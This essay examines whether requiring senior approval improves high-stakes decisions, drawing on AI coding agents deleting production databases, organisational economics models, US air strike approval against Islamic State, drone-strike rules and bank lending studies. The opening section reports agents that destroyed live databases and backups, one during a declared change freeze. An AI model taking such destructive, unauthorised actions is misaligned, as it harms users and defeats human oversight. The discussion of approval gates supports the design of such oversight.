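# Does Senior Approval of High-Stakes AI Actions Improve Decisions?

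## What a senior approval rule does and when it pays

A senior approval rule requires a person of high rank or long experience to approve a consequential action before it goes ahead. Armies, banks and hospitals have long used such rules, and companies now extend them to AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal. It runs commands, edits files and calls other software, and uses the results to choose its next step. Suppose an agent is tidying a company's cloud account and asks to delete a production database, the live one that holds customers' data. Who should have to approve the deletion, and would that person's approval improve the outcome?

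Alexey Grigorev, who founded DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs free data engineering courses, approved a similar request. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he described using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on a second website from a new laptop. The agent used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. The new laptop had no state file, so Terraform began to build about a hundred resources when the job needed five or six. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new ones. He then brought over an archive from the old laptop, and the agent unpacked the production state file into its working folder. When the agent next proposed "terraform destroy", which removes everything in the state file, Grigorev agreed because deleting leftovers one by one seemed pointless.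 But the state file now described the live site, so the command deleted the site's database and its automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service had a hidden copy and restored the database about a day later.

Grigorev was the approver in this case, since the command needed his consent to run. He gave it in conversation, having switched off the agent's permission prompts. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, notes that users can make Claude Code ask before certain actions, but some coders prefer to let it run to save time. In other cases nobody consented. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the cloud provider. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2025), an agent on the Replit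 platform wiped a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. A rule that exists only as an instruction to the agent is weak protection. To be effective, it has to withhold the credential, the recorded permission to take or approve a class of actions, until the approver agrees.

Different approvers can catch different problems. The agent's user knows what the job was and can answer in seconds, but also wants it finished. A colleague has less stake in the job and may think to open the folder, but has to be interrupted and given some explanation. An executive can consider things that neither of them sees, such as a contract that requires the company to keep the data, but will probably decide some hours later, from a two-line summary.

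### What "senior" can mean

A senior approver is an approver whom an organisation has chosen for rank or long experience, and who is usually not the person closest to the work. The word "senior" runs together at least five properties, which need not occur in the same person:

- Rank is the power to make a refusal stick. It adds nothing by itself to anyone's ability to spot a bad request.
- Experience is a memory of many similar requests and how they turned out.
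- Independent incentives mean that the approver gains nothing from the request going through.
- A wider view takes in consequences outside the requester's own job, such as another team that depends on the same database.
- Accountability means that the approver answers for the result. That is a reason to look hard, and also a reason to refuse anything that might look bad later.

Grigorev had rank as the founder and experience as a Terraform teacher whose courses, by Rootly's account, have reached more than 100,000 people. He was also accountable, since the database was his, and he blames himself rather than the agent. He was not independent of the task, because earlier that day he had overruled Claude Code's advice to keep the new website in a separate Terraform project, in order to save money. But he most needed to know that the list had changed, and a junior colleague who opened the folder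 would have been more likely to find this out than a chief technology officer reading a summary.

People who distrust senior approval fear three failures, each with a different remedy. Rubber-stamping is approving a request without a review that could have led to refusal. A high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because if ten requests in a thousand are harmful, a perfect approver still approves 99% of them all. Delay is the time lost waiting for an answer, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Distance from information is the loss of relevant facts between the person who gathered them and the person who decides. An executive who reads every request with care can still decide badly because the summary left out the state file, and telling the executive to be more diligent won't fix that.

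### The cost-benefit test

Take an approval tier, a class of actions that share the same approval requirement. Let p be the share of requests in it that would do harm, and L the average loss when a harmful one goes ahead. The approver's detection rate, d, is the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses. The wrongful refusal rate, f, is the share of harmless requests that meet the same fate. B is the value of a harmless action, and c is the cost of review and delay per request. Requiring approval beats letting everything through when

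p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·B + c

The left side is the loss the approver prevents per request. The right side is the loss from good work the approver blocks, plus the burden of reviewing the request.

Suppose that agents make 1,000 deletion requests in a year. Ten are harmful and would cost $100,000 each, and the other 990 are worth $200 each. Each review costs $50, and the approver wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless requests. The rule then costs $59,900 a year, made up of $50,000 for reviews and $9,900 for wrongful refusals. Stopping all ten harmful deletions would save $1 million, so the rule pays if the approver catches more than about 6% of them, which even a rather inattentive approver could do. These figures are invented, and the conclusion is much more sensitive to some of them than to others.

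| Change to the example | Detection rate at which approval breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Half of harmless requests wrongly refused | 15% |
| Harmless action worth $5,000 | 30% |
| Review and delay cost $500 per request | 51% |
| One harmful request in 1,000 | 60% |
| Loss of $5,000 per harmful act | None: even a perfect approver costs more than the harm |

The last row matters in practice because engineers can often change L. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full, and that its cloud provider then extended a policy of holding deleted data for 48 hours before destroying it. If a grace period like that cuts the loss from $100,000 to $5,000, any approver at $50 a request costs more than they save in this example. After-the-fact review, which examines actions already taken, also becomes a serious alternative because some of the loss can still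 be prevented at that point.

Two of the quantities are hard to estimate. An organisation can rarely observe d directly, because refused requests are not carried out and no one sees whether they would have caused harm. The rule may also change p. A requester who knows that a vice-president will read the request may prepare it better, or may check it less, believing that checking is now the vice-president's job.

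### Two approvers in a row

The test compares one approver with none, but many senior approval rules add a second approver to a first. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz model the effect of this addition in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). They set aside bad motives and assume only that people make mistakes. In their model, an organisation faces good and bad projects. Each evaluator judges a project imperfectly and passes on only a yes or no, even if he or she knows more.

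If one evaluator approves a given type of project with probability q, two evaluators who must both agree approve it with probability q². If either can approve it alone, the second reviews whatever the first rejected, so the probability is q + (1 − q)q, or q(2 − q). Sah and Stiglitz call the first arrangement a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy. Suppose each evaluator approves 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. A hierarchy then approves 81% of good projects and 9% of bad ones, while a polyarchy approves 99% and 51%. Compared with a single evaluator, requiring a second approval reduces the share of bad projects approved by 21 percentage points and increases the share of good projects rejected by 9, and whether that is a good trade depends on the stakes.

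Their rule depends on what the organisation would want to do if both evaluators reviewed every project and disagreed. The second review has value only if the organisation would rather refuse in those cases. With the percentages above, the evaluators disagree on 18% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. In the database example, approving requests with split verdicts would yield about $36 of useful work per request and $420 of expected loss, so refusing them is clearly right, even though harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

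That comparison leaves out the cost of the review. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that their formula omits the time that extra levels take, the errors people make in communicating, and the order in which people see the projects. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) include the cost of evaluation and look for the best size of organisation. Including this cost considerably changes the answer for databases. A first approver of the quality just described refuses seven of the ten harmful requests and 99 of the harmless ones, which leaves 894 for the second approver. An equally good second approver stops another 2.1 harmful deletions on average, which saves $210,000. At $50 a review, the second look costs about $62,500, including wrongful refusals, so it is well worth having. At $500 a review, a plausible price for an executive and a day's wait, it costs about $465,000,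 far more than it saves, although the same executive would have been worth the cost as the only approver.

All of this assumes that the second approver decides independently. If the second approves whatever the first has passed, the pair lets through 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, just as the first would alone, and the rule only adds delay. Partial deference also removes most of the benefit. If the second approver examines one request in five and approves the rest, about 26% of bad projects still pass, compared with 9% when the second examines every request independently. Two diligent people who read the same wrong summary will also tend to miss the same things.

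Adding a senior approver can make decisions worse. Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) notes that an organisation's structure affects the errors individuals make as well as how those errors combine. Suppose the first approver relaxes because a senior person will look next, and passes 60% of harmful requests instead of 30%. If the senior person defers to the first approver, the organisation now approves twice as many harmful requests as it did with a single approver.

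An appeal route can rescue some of the good requests that strict approval would refuse. Sah and Stiglitz show that mixed structures can beat a lone evaluator on both kinds of error. Suppose both members of a pair must approve a request, and any request they refuse goes to a second pair under the same rule. If one person alone would pass 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, this arrangement passes 96% of the good and 17% of the bad. With enough such layers, screening approaches perfect accuracy, however fallible the evaluators, provided that they do better than chance. But even two pairs may mean four people reviewing one request, and the second pair must judge afresh, which is hard to arrange once they know that the first pair said no.

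### Who really decides

A senior person may defer readily out of laziness, or because deferring is the sensible choice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains the second case by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows much less than the subordinate and broadly trusts the subordinate's aims will usually do worse by overruling than by agreeing. The subordinate then effectively makes the decision, even though the superior signs it.

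In their model, the superior and the subordinate both spend effort on learning which project is best. If the superior finds out, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, if there is one. Suppose the superior has a 20% chance of finding out and the subordinate an 80% chance. Although the superior formally decides everything, her choice prevails in 20% of cases and the subordinate's in 64%. In the remaining 16%, neither knows enough to act.

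The more the superior learns, the more often she overrules the subordinate, and the less reason the subordinate has to find anything out. This is the main argument for delegation, or moving the authority to decide to a lower level. Suppose that a project the subordinate likes gives the superior, on average, 70% of what her own favourite would. Under the numbers above, she expects about 65% of the best possible result, before counting anyone's effort. If handing over the decision raised the subordinate's success rate to 95% and lowered hers to 10%, she would expect 67%, a slight gain that comes from the subordinate's extra work.

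Aghion and Tirole's result applies only partly to deleting databases. They limit it to initiative, the search for good projects that nobody has yet identified. Where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax fraud, closer checking makes people behave better. Grigorev's agent was in both situations at once, because choosing how to reorganise a cloud account looks more like a search for good projects, while destroying live customer data looks more like a known wrong.

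Aghion and Tirole's account of why superiors rubber-stamp does carry over to AI approvals. A superior with too many matters under her authority cannot learn about each, so she endorses proposals she would have rejected had she looked into them. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat, because subordinates work harder if they can count on being left alone, and they would not believe a manager who only promised not to interfere. Overload therefore encourages ideas but makes rare disasters harder to catch. Urgency also leads to rubber-stamping. The shorter the useful life of a decision, the sooner it is best to stop investigating and approve, and if trust is high enough the superior does not investigate at all. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which a superior who could overrule lets small matters pass to keep subordinates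 motivated, but an outside observer would see a long run of approvals in either case.

How much a superior can learn from a subordinate depends on the kind of information. Hard information, such as audited accounts, can be checked by anyone. Soft information is a judgement that is difficult to pass on, such as an engineer's sense that something about a server is odd. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior can treat soft information only as a suggestion. Studies of bank lending have measured how much of it is lost as it passes up the hierarchy. A subordinate whose aims differ from the superior's may also withhold information, because a better-informed superior overrules more often.

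A footnote in the same paper is more useful for thinking about AI agents than much of the main argument. In the basic model, an uninformed superior can safely approve the subordinate's proposal because it never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole then add a project that would seriously harm her. Formal authority now matters even if she is uninformed, because she can refuse until the subordinate produces hard information that rules the harmful project out. For a command that might delete a database, that information could be the list of resources the command will remove, which Terraform can generate before it removes anything. An approver could insist on seeing that list and check it for the word "production" without being senior in any of the five senses.

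Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the superior may later evaluate the work and stop it. Stopping the work has drawbacks for the superior, so she does it only when continuing would cause a large loss. This arrangement preserves more of the subordinate's initiative than prior approval does, and gives the superior more control than full delegation. It doesn't help with an action that becomes irreversible in nine seconds.

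### Sending only the hard cases up

So far, every request in the tier has gone to the approver. In the economist Luis Garicano's 2000 model, knowledge is costly to acquire and managers' time is scarce, so workers learn to solve the common problems and pass on only those they can't solve. These go to people who specialise in rarer problems, who may pass them further. Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority, but in Garicano's model the next level has more knowledge, which would be wasted on routine matters.

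A manager can support more workers when they solve more problems themselves. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and a manager can answer five questions a day. If workers solve half their problems, one manager can support ten of them. If they solve 90%, the same manager can support fifty. When asking is easy, however, workers learn less and ask more. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, their survey of this research, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg say that early empirical work has confirmed many of the theory's main implications, though they helped build the theory.

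The model is attractive for approval rules because an executive can study each of twenty difficult requests a month, but not each of a thousand. But it relies on the person at the bottom recognising a problem that she cannot solve. People tend to notice when they are stuck, but they often do not notice that a request is harmful. Neither Grigorev nor his agent thought the last command was a hard case; it looked like the end of a clean-up. An agent told to escalate when unsure would have had no reason to escalate.

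The alternative is to escalate by type of action, so that any action that can delete a production database needs senior approval, however confident the requester is. This rule would have caught Grigorev's command if it had been applied to what the state file actually contained rather than what he and the agent believed it contained. But it also escalates every routine deletion of the same type, so a smaller share of the requests the approver sees are harmful. When one request in a thousand is harmful, the approver already has to catch 60% of the harmful ones to justify the time spent on reviews.

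## Air strikes: approval by generals, colonels or the White House

From August 2014 to March 2019, the United States and its allies bombed Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. In the first two and a half years, the US military moved the authority to approve strikes down from a four-star general to colonels. Refusing or delaying a strike could let fighters escape to attack a town, while approving one too readily could kill civilians living in the targeted building.

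### Who could approve a strike

Central Command, the US headquarters responsible for the Middle East, required a more senior leader's approval for any strike that might kill even one civilian. It did this by setting a "noncombatant casualty cutoff value" of zero, as *The Air War Against the Islamic State* (2021), a history by Tarini, Haberman and Zeman for the RAND Corporation, explains. Many officers believed that the White House had imposed this value, but senior Obama officials disputed that.

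General Lloyd Austin, who led Central Command, approved the first strikes himself. Lieutenant General James Terry, who commanded the task force running the war, was then the only approver for a while. In autumn 2014 one-star generals took over the routine strikes, but the riskier ones stayed with Central Command in Florida for another year. The airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth writes in *Gradualism to a Fault* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021) that in September 2015 Central Command handed more of its authority to the new task force commander, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who passed it on to his one-star generals. About a year later MacFarland's successor, Stephen Townsend, extended it to colonels. Lambeth says that only then were there enough approvers to cover every hour of the day. Tarini and colleagues describe the last step a little differently, as a December 2016 order that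 let American combat advisers alongside Iraqi troops approve strikes, although most requests still went through the same command posts.

The limit on civilian deaths loosened at the same time. Six defence officials who spoke anonymously to Military Times in 2016 said that commanders, who had previously been allowed to accept civilian deaths only in a few very limited cases, could now accept up to ten in several areas. The riskiest missions still went to the White House. Tarini and colleagues give a milder account, in which the permitted number rose slightly and the goal remained zero. Either way, approvers became more junior in the same months as their instructions became more permissive, so either change could have caused a difference in results after autumn 2015.

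### Inside a strike cell

Most approvals took place in strike cells, command posts in cities such as Baghdad and Erbil from which American officers directed aircraft in support of Iraqi and Syrian troops. In earlier wars, the controllers who guide aircraft onto targets usually stood at the front with the troops they were helping. In this war they could not do so until late December 2016, and relied on drone video instead.

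Local fighters, an aircrew or the cell itself spotted a possible target. The cell then checked that it was the enemy, looked for civilians nearby, confirmed that a strike would fit the rules of engagement and chose a weapon. A one-star general decided whether to strike, and in Iraq an Iraqi or Kurdish official also had to agree. Pilots reported that the process routinely took more than half an hour and sometimes took several hours.

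The cell provided a real check because it could compare its partners' reports with the drone video. But messages from the front often arrived late or garbled, and the video could not show who was inside a building. A senior official told Military Times that it was hard to know whether civilians had been trapped inside buildings hit in this way. A colonel, a one-star general and a four-star general watching the same video would all have had that difficulty.

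The battle for Kobani, a Syrian border town that Islamic State besieged in late 2014, suggests that rank was not the main cause of delay either. No one below a one-star general could approve strikes in this period, yet the air commander said that strikes at Kobani took minutes to authorise. Islamic State had massed its forces there, a clear front line separated them from the defenders, and no host government had to agree to the strikes. Airmen also remembered the rules as unusually permissive. Approvers of the same rank could evidently decide much faster when the facts were clear and fewer people had to consent.

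Planned strikes on fixed targets moved far more slowly. They usually required a set number of hours of uninterrupted drone video to establish whether civilians came and went, and the count restarted if the video was interrupted. Preparing such a target took three to six weeks. Islamic State learned to move important facilities every two weeks where it expected attacks, so strikes were often approved on buildings it had already left. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the American ground commander created a shorter process of 24 to 48 hours. The main cause of delay was gathering the evidence the rules required, so letting a more junior officer approve these strikes would have saved little time.

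### Did central approval prolong the war?

Lambeth argues that the campaign against Islamic State lasted at least two years longer than necessary. He says specialists in South Carolina had prepared files on the group's cash stores and oil facilities as early as 2015, but the White House rejected the strikes for fear of killing civilians. Once commanders had more freedom, the number of weapons dropped rose from fewer than 200 in August 2014 to more than 3,000 a month by July 2016, and Islamic State began to lose ground.

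Tarini and colleagues agree that central approval held the air force back. In the first ten months, only 26% of the aircraft sent to attack ground targets dropped anything, compared with 57% in the next ten. But an aircraft could return with its bombs without having been refused permission to strike. Most crews took off without a target and circled until somebody found one, and for most of the first year the Iraqi army was not attacking, so Islamic State's fighters could stay hidden in the cities. The increase followed ground offensives and better intelligence as well as looser rules, so it cannot be used to estimate how many good strikes the generals had blocked.

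Much of Lambeth's complaint is about strategy and targeting skill rather than approval. He reports that after a decade of supporting ground troops, air staffs had nearly forgotten how to judge which fixed targets mattered most to an enemy, so even a colonel with full authority in early 2015 would have had few good target files to approve. It is also unclear whether the blocked strikes would have made much difference. Tarini and colleagues find that the later attacks on oil and cash hurt Islamic State less than the coalition thought, because most of its income came from taxing and extorting the people it ruled. Taking that income away required capturing the cities, and the Iraqi and Syrian forces who eventually did so needed time to train.

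Central approval probably did make the coalition miss some opportunities, especially in the first weeks, when Islamic State still moved in the open. But the evidence doesn't support the counterfactual behind the claim of two years. A count of missed targets also leaves out a political benefit of central approval. Iraq had invited the Americans in and could have withdrawn the invitation if they had killed many Iraqis.

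### The civilian deaths of 2017

The heaviest fighting took place in Mosul, from October 2016 to July 2017, and in Raqqa, Islamic State's Syrian capital, which fell in October 2017. Townsend's order came about two months into the battle for Mosul. Estimates of how many civilians the coalition killed differ widely. *Through the Rubble* (2020), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, estimates at least 1,600 deaths in Raqqa alone. Another count, cited in Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently's *Civilian Casualties*, had identified 744 civilians killed there, with reports of hundreds more. The coalition accepted responsibility for far fewer deaths. According to Airwars' *Death in the City* (2018), its admissions grew during 2016 and 2017, but it dismissed many more reports as "non-credible", and this imbalance was especially large at Raqqa.

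The official numbers were low partly because of how the military investigated reports of civilian casualties. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) found that the military often rejected reports without seeking enough outside information, and that it demanded stronger evidence than its stated standard required. It cites an internal review which found that 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017 were identified through outside reports. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) suggests one reason is that an officer who judged the risk to be low before approving a strike sees little point in searching for bodies afterwards. This weakens the case for experienced approvers of any rank, because someone who has approved 500 strikes but heard about only a small fraction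 of the deaths has mainly learned to underestimate the risk to civilians.

The Pentagon asked RAND to examine Raqqa in particular. The researchers did not accuse anyone of breaking the laws of war, and Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that they attributed most of the harm to conditions on the ground and poor intelligence. CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians* summarises their account of the coalition's choices. The coalition encircled the city to finish the war sooner, which pushed the fighters deeper into it and left civilians without a safe way out. It used few ground troops of its own, so the people directing strikes could not reliably tell residents from fighters. Its Syrian partners had received about an hour of training in the laws of war. Kaufman reports for CNN that RAND gave these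 strategic choices more weight than other causes of the harm.

Senior people decide on encirclement and troop numbers, and requiring a general to approve individual strikes again would not have changed those decisions or given the general any information about who was in the cellar.

Delegation may still have increased the deaths. The timing fits, but several other things changed within months of Townsend's order. The fighting moved into two large, densely built cities. A new administration took office in January 2017 and, in Lambeth's account, reduced the limits on commanders. Coalition aircraft also released more weapons, from about 2,090 a month up to March 2016 to about 3,230 a month over the next sixteen months, based on totals from Tarini and colleagues. Differences between the ground forces mattered too. The coalition averaged 189 strikes a month during the liberation of Mosul and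 704 a month in Raqqa, where its partners had almost no heavy weapons of their own. Townsend's order came before most of the fighting in Mosul and all of the battle for Raqqa, so its timing can explain little of that difference.

Delegation may well have contributed by increasing the number of strikes. Even if colonels judge each request as well as generals do, having enough of them to answer at any hour means that more strikes go ahead and more go wrong. In the terms used for the database example, the detection rate stays the same while more harmful requests get through. To find out whether colonels also judged worse, a researcher would need to compare similar requests, from the same place and weeks, that went to approvers of different ranks. None of these studies includes that comparison.

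### Self-defence and other ways into a faster category

An approval rule based on categories depends on whoever assigns each request to a category. US targeting practice assigns points for the kinds of harm a strike might cause, and a higher total sends the decision to a higher commander, according to Lawfare. Staff below that commander estimate the harm. If they miss a family and report no civilians, a zero-casualty rule doesn't send the strike up for approval, so the senior approver can't catch the mistake. The same problem arose when Grigorev's database was deleted, because neither he nor his agent thought the command was dangerous.

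Self-defence strikes are approved faster because troops under fire cannot wait while headquarters studies hours of video. War on the Rocks cites the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, where restrictions had kept the Marines from protecting themselves properly. At Raqqa, however, the coalition also used "self-defense" strikes to protect its Syrian partners. RAND found that officers carried these out with little time and limited intelligence, and that this raised the risk to civilians.

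That finding shows that strikes in the self-defence category received less examination and were more dangerous as a result, but it does not show that units chose the label to avoid a general's review. An officer who sincerely believes that allies are in danger would file much the same request as one who is tired of waiting, so it is hard to tell from outside which motive was present. A partner force advancing through a city is also nearly always in some danger, so a broad definition of self-defence can cover much of an offensive without anyone lying.

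The ground commander in Mosul did the same thing openly. The normal process for planned strikes was too slow to be useful, so he created a category between planned and immediate strikes, with a shorter process. Tarini and colleagues credit that process with helping to defeat Islamic State there. But when one category is much slower than the next, people with urgent work will look for ways to use the faster one. They will put borderline cases in it unless someone other than the requester applies the definition or later checks a sample of the labels.

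### The "near certainty" standard in Pakistan

The Obama administration tightened its rules for drone strikes in Pakistan, which was not a declared war zone. Under the earlier standard of "reasonable certainty", operators could attack people whose behaviour resembled that of militants, such as young men exercising at an apparent training camp. In May 2013 Obama announced four conditions. The target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and there had to be near certainty both that the target was the right person and that no civilians would die.

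Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, tried to measure the effect. They used records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which collects news reports and official statements about each strike, and took the midpoint between its lowest and highest estimates of the dead. Their method, a regression discontinuity in time, looks for a sudden jump at the date a policy begins. In simplified form it fits

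deaths in month m = α + β·(1 if the policy is in force, otherwise 0) + f(date) + error

where f(date) captures the gradual trend and β is the jump. If nothing else changed abruptly at that moment, β is the effect of the policy.

They dated the change to July 2011, almost two years before the speech, because officials told them that the new standard was already in use by then. Their data include 607 civilian deaths in 263 strikes before that month, or 2.3 per strike, and 90 deaths in 167 strikes afterwards, or 0.5 per strike. The share of the dead who were combatants rose from 69% to 95%. In their preferred model, civilian deaths fell at that point by about 12 a month and two per strike. To estimate how many deaths the policy prevented, they gave each later strike a death toll drawn at random from the earlier strikes under Obama, repeated this 5,000 times, and arrived at about 320.

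The drop is hard to doubt, but its cause is less certain. Raman and colleagues based the July 2011 date on interviews and confirmed it by searching the casualty data for the point where the trend broke. A test for a sudden fall will tend to find one at a date chosen partly because deaths fell then. None of the main results passes the usual 5% test on the most cautious of the paper's three calculations, and widening the window to four years on each side cuts the monthly estimate from about 12.6 to 8.5. The study has no comparison country because the records for Afghanistan, the only plausible candidate, were too thin. Raman and colleagues also found no significant sudden change when they looked at individual strikes rather than monthly totals.

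Some scholars had already offered other explanations, such as better drones or fewer strikes, and the lawyer Jameel Jaffer judged that the stricter policy had only a marginal effect. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the most dangerous leaders may already have been dead by 2011, which would have left less urgent targets and more time to wait for a clear shot. They reply that neither the number of strikes nor the number of combatants killed changed abruptly at the cutoff. This is evidence against the idea that the campaign was simply winding down, but it doesn't rule out greater patience with each target.

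Even if the estimate is right, it cannot show that senior approval saved lives. Over the same period, the administration demanded stronger evidence and added layers of review, including legal review, final approval at policy level and some outside oversight. Because the estimate relies on a single date, it can measure only the combined effect of these changes. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to the stricter evidence standard. They name three steps before the final decision that received closer scrutiny: the intelligence officer's assessment, the estimate of harm to bystanders, and the legal advice. Their formula for strike approval does not include the approver's rank.

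In Iraq, doubt about whether a strike met the zero-casualty threshold was a reason to ask someone more senior, who could still approve it, whereas under the near-certainty rule in Pakistan, doubt about civilians was a reason to refuse. Such a rule gives even a junior approver firm grounds for saying no, though it can shift danger to other people. Raman and colleagues recall that when General Stanley McChrystal encouraged "courageous restraint" in Afghanistan, more civilians survived and more American soldiers were hurt or killed.

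### Maven and the Minab school strike

Targets reached approvers much faster in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). At the half-hour per strike that pilots complained about in Iraq, 1,000 approvals would take 500 hours, or about 21 approvers working for 24 hours without a break. Planners may have examined many of the targets beforehand, in which case safety depended on whether their work was still correct when the strike took place.

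One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. It has not been established who or what was responsible. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

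Amodei's statement that a human decides is compatible with all three explanations in the press, but each would call for a different fix. If the intelligence was out of date, the approver may have read the file carefully and still seen a legitimate target, and the remedy is to check the age of the information before anyone signs. If officers ignored warnings, someone had the right facts but no power to stop the strike. Too much reliance on AI would suggest rubber-stamping, and the important evidence would be how long each approver spent on a target and how often any of them refused one.

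## Bank loans: what happens when a more senior officer decides

None of the air strike studies could separate the effect of the approver's rank from the effect of the kind of request that reached them. Bank lending offers a better chance to do so because a bank's written rules usually determine in advance who must approve an application, based on things like loan size and the borrower's credit rating. Two similar borrowers can therefore get different approvers because one falls just over a limit. Missed payments also appear in the bank's records without an investigation, unlike many of the civilian deaths in Raqqa. But as with refused database deletions, nobody sees how the refused loans would have turned out.

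### What a distant approver relies on

*Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) examined the files of all 424 corporate clients that a large multinational bank had in Argentina in 1998. The average credit line was $16.6 million. A loan officer gathered the information on each firm, partly by visiting its premises and interviewing its managers, but an officer at any of five levels could make the final decision. Loan officers decided 27% of the cases, the next level up decided 37%, and the top three levels decided the rest.

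The hard information in each file came from audited accounts. For the soft information, the loan officer graded the firm from 1 to 7 on 18 questions, such as how professional its managers were. A grade is not strictly soft information once it is written down, but nobody else can check it, and a reader in another city may not know whether the officer grades generously.

Liberti and Mian estimated how much each kind of information affected the credit a firm received. In simplified form, their equation is

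log(credit) = α + a·H + b·S + m·M + a′·(H × M) + b′·(S × M) + error

H and S are the hard and soft scores, measured in standard deviations. M is 1 for decisions made at the top three levels and 0 for those made at the two lower levels. So b is the weight of the soft score at the two lower levels, and b′ is the change in that weight at the top three.

They found that b was 0.41, which means that a firm with a soft score one standard deviation better got about 50% more credit. Since b′ was −0.43, the soft score made almost no difference at the higher levels. The weight of the hard score rose from −0.04 at the lower levels to 0.80 at the higher ones, where a firm with a hard score one standard deviation better got more than twice as much credit. Liberti and Mian suggest that the lower levels seemed to ignore audited accounts because officers who expected to decide the case themselves, or with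 a close colleague, had already built the accounts into their grades.

The firms sent to higher levels were larger and riskier, and accounts may simply be a better guide to such firms. Liberti and Mian therefore compared firms whose information the same loan officer had collected, which removes differences in officers' skill. They also used the bank's credit manual, which assigned firms to levels by 19 characteristics with fixed cut-offs. Applying the manual by hand reproduces the level of all 424 firms, so the officers had no discretion over the level. Liberti and Mian controlled for the gradual effect of each characteristic, so their comparison relied mainly on the jumps at the cut-offs, where nearly identical firms got different approvers. With both controls, the weight of soft information still fell by 0.68 at the higher levels, and the weight of hard information rose by 0.82.

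The change came all at once at the third level, after two levels that treated information in much the same way. Second-level approvers always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, while those at the fourth and fifth levels never did. Third-level approvers worked in the loan officer's branch for 17 firms and elsewhere for 37, which allows a comparison between approvers of equal rank at different distances. The distant ones relied much more on the accounts. They also seemed to rely less on the grades, but with only 54 firms that difference could be due to chance.

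Senior approvers discounted a loan officer's grades much less when the officer had been at the bank for seven years or more, presumably because they had learned from repeated contact how to interpret the grades. This finding is fragile, since it loses statistical significance if the officers are split at the median length of service instead.

Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms approved at high and low levels, but Argentina's economic collapse in 2001 makes those outcomes a poor measure of how good the 1998 decisions were. The senior approvers may have disregarded good judgements, or they may have been right to give less weight to grades they could not check.

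### An extra layer in Indian branches

Skrastins and Vig (2019) measured harm in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, a study of a state-owned Indian bank with about 2,000 branches between 1999 and 2006. The bank upgraded a branch when its loans and deposits stayed above a fixed threshold for two years, and downgraded it when they stayed below. About 500 branches changed level. An upgraded branch received more staff and a more senior manager, who added a layer to its hierarchy and could approve larger loans.

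The main results concern first-time individual borrowers who wanted less than 500,000 rupees, or about $11,000. Junior managers could approve these loans in any branch. After a branch upgrade, they kept this power but had a boss in the building who could overrule them. The study therefore examines closer supervision rather than a requirement for senior consent. It bears directly on Aghion and Tirole's argument that people find out less when they expect to be overruled.

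Skrastins and Vig used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each reorganised branch with the change in branches that were not reorganised. For example, if late payments rose by 2 percentage points in upgraded branches and by 0.6 points elsewhere over the same quarters, the estimated effect would be 1.4 points. The method assumes that, without the reorganisations, both groups would have followed the same trend. They did follow the same trend in the quarters just before the reorganisations, which makes the assumption more credible.

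An added layer reduced new lending by 9.9%, as branches lent to fewer borrowers and made smaller loans. The share of lending that was at least 60 days late within a year rose by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 4.2%, and the annual return on loans fell by one point from 7%. Skrastins and Vig describe these changes as about 30% more delinquency and 15% lower returns. When they compared branches only with others in the same district, the rise in late lending shrank to 0.9 points and the fall in returns to 0.6 points, but both remained clear.

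These branches lent less but had more defaults. Stricter approval alone should have reduced defaults, so staff had apparently become worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. Loan sizes also became more alike, as one would expect if staff were relying on the same few facts about every borrower.

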